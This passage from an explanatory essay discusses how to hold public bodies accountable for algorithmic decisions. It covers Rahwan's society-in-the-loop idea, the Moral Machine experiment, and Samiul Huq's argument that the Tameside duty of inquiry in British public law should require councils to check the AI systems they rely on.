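This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system, which is fairer than leaving rejected applicants to prove that it failed. But a council might approve hundreds of pages that nobody has read, which would be rubber-stamping at a higher level. It might also reject a system that works. Aziz Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective algorithm for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and that people then found such pipes far less often. Green's proposal also covers only government, so private employers would need a different rule.

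In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan argues that one human supervisor isn't enough when a system affects many people whose interests conflict. He says society as a whole needs to agree on the values the system should follow and on how to divide its benefits and burdens, then check that the system complies. Rahwan describes this as a human in the loop combined with a social contract.

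For hiring software, the public might decide how many good applicants an employer may wrongly reject to save time, or whether it may consider career breaks. These are value judgments that an engineer or a manager now often makes without asking anyone.

How society would answer is much less clear. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Rahwan and colleagues published in 2018, people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Their preferences differed considerably between cultures. A majority may also prefer something unfair, such as penalising people who took time off to care for children. A job applicant who voted on the rules along with millions of others still has nobody to contact if the software misreads her CV.

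### What did the official know about the software?

British public law offers a way to examine a system through the official who relies on it. The safeguards for automated decisions in the new British data protection rules don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that an older duty can fill part of this gap.

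The duty comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After an election in 1976, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time. He ordered it to carry out the original plan. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them.

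Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should also have to inquire into the system, and that the more an authority relies on it, the more it should have to find out. Suppose a council uses software to score applications for emergency housing. A housing officer reads a family's file, sees a low score and refuses them. She may know everything about the family and still not know whether the software works for people in their situation. On Huq's argument, the council may have acted unlawfully if the score strongly influenced her and nobody had checked that the software was suitable and reliable.

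The officer would remain the decision-maker, but the court would consider work that other people did long before she opened the file. Sales suggests that judges might examine whether the software's inputs have a justifiable link to the decision, how accurate the software is in practice, the importance of the factors it leaves out, and how certain it is that the inputs cause the outcome it predicts. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where important data came from or how good the data are.

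The idea that a public body must investigate more than the individual case isn't entirely new. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* discusses the Tameside duty in relation to public bodies that fail to collect data on their own processes. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal reached a similar result under a different law, the duty of public bodies to consider equality. South Wales Police had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Officers reviewed each match before acting on it, but the court did not think this was enough, because people also misidentify faces.

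The courts have set a low standard for the Tameside duty. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides how much to investigate, and that a judge should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks judges can keep the existing standard, because information about a system's reliability may be so central to a decision that it would be irrational to proceed without it. His approach is easier for a court to adopt, but a council might meet that standard with a supplier's brochure and one favourable test.

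Enforcement is a bigger weakness. A person challenging a decision has to apply for judicial review, usually within three months, and may need an expert to explain the software. Courts normally work from written evidence and don't order the authority to disclose documents, although it has a duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. Sales expects judges will have to accept more expert evidence and perhaps allow cross-examination, which would add to the cost. He also asks whether a claimant would have to prove that the entire system is flawed. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has concluded that judicial review isn't well suited to automated decisions, according to Local Government Lawyer. The Commission plans to recommend a new legal framework.

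The Tameside duty binds only public authorities, so it would not help an applicant rejected by a private company. Even a council's ordinary hiring usually comes under employment law instead. A family that wins its case may still not get a home, because the court would normally send the decision back and the council could refuse them again after proper inquiries. But if those inquiries showed the score was unreliable, the council would find it hard to justify using it on anyone else.
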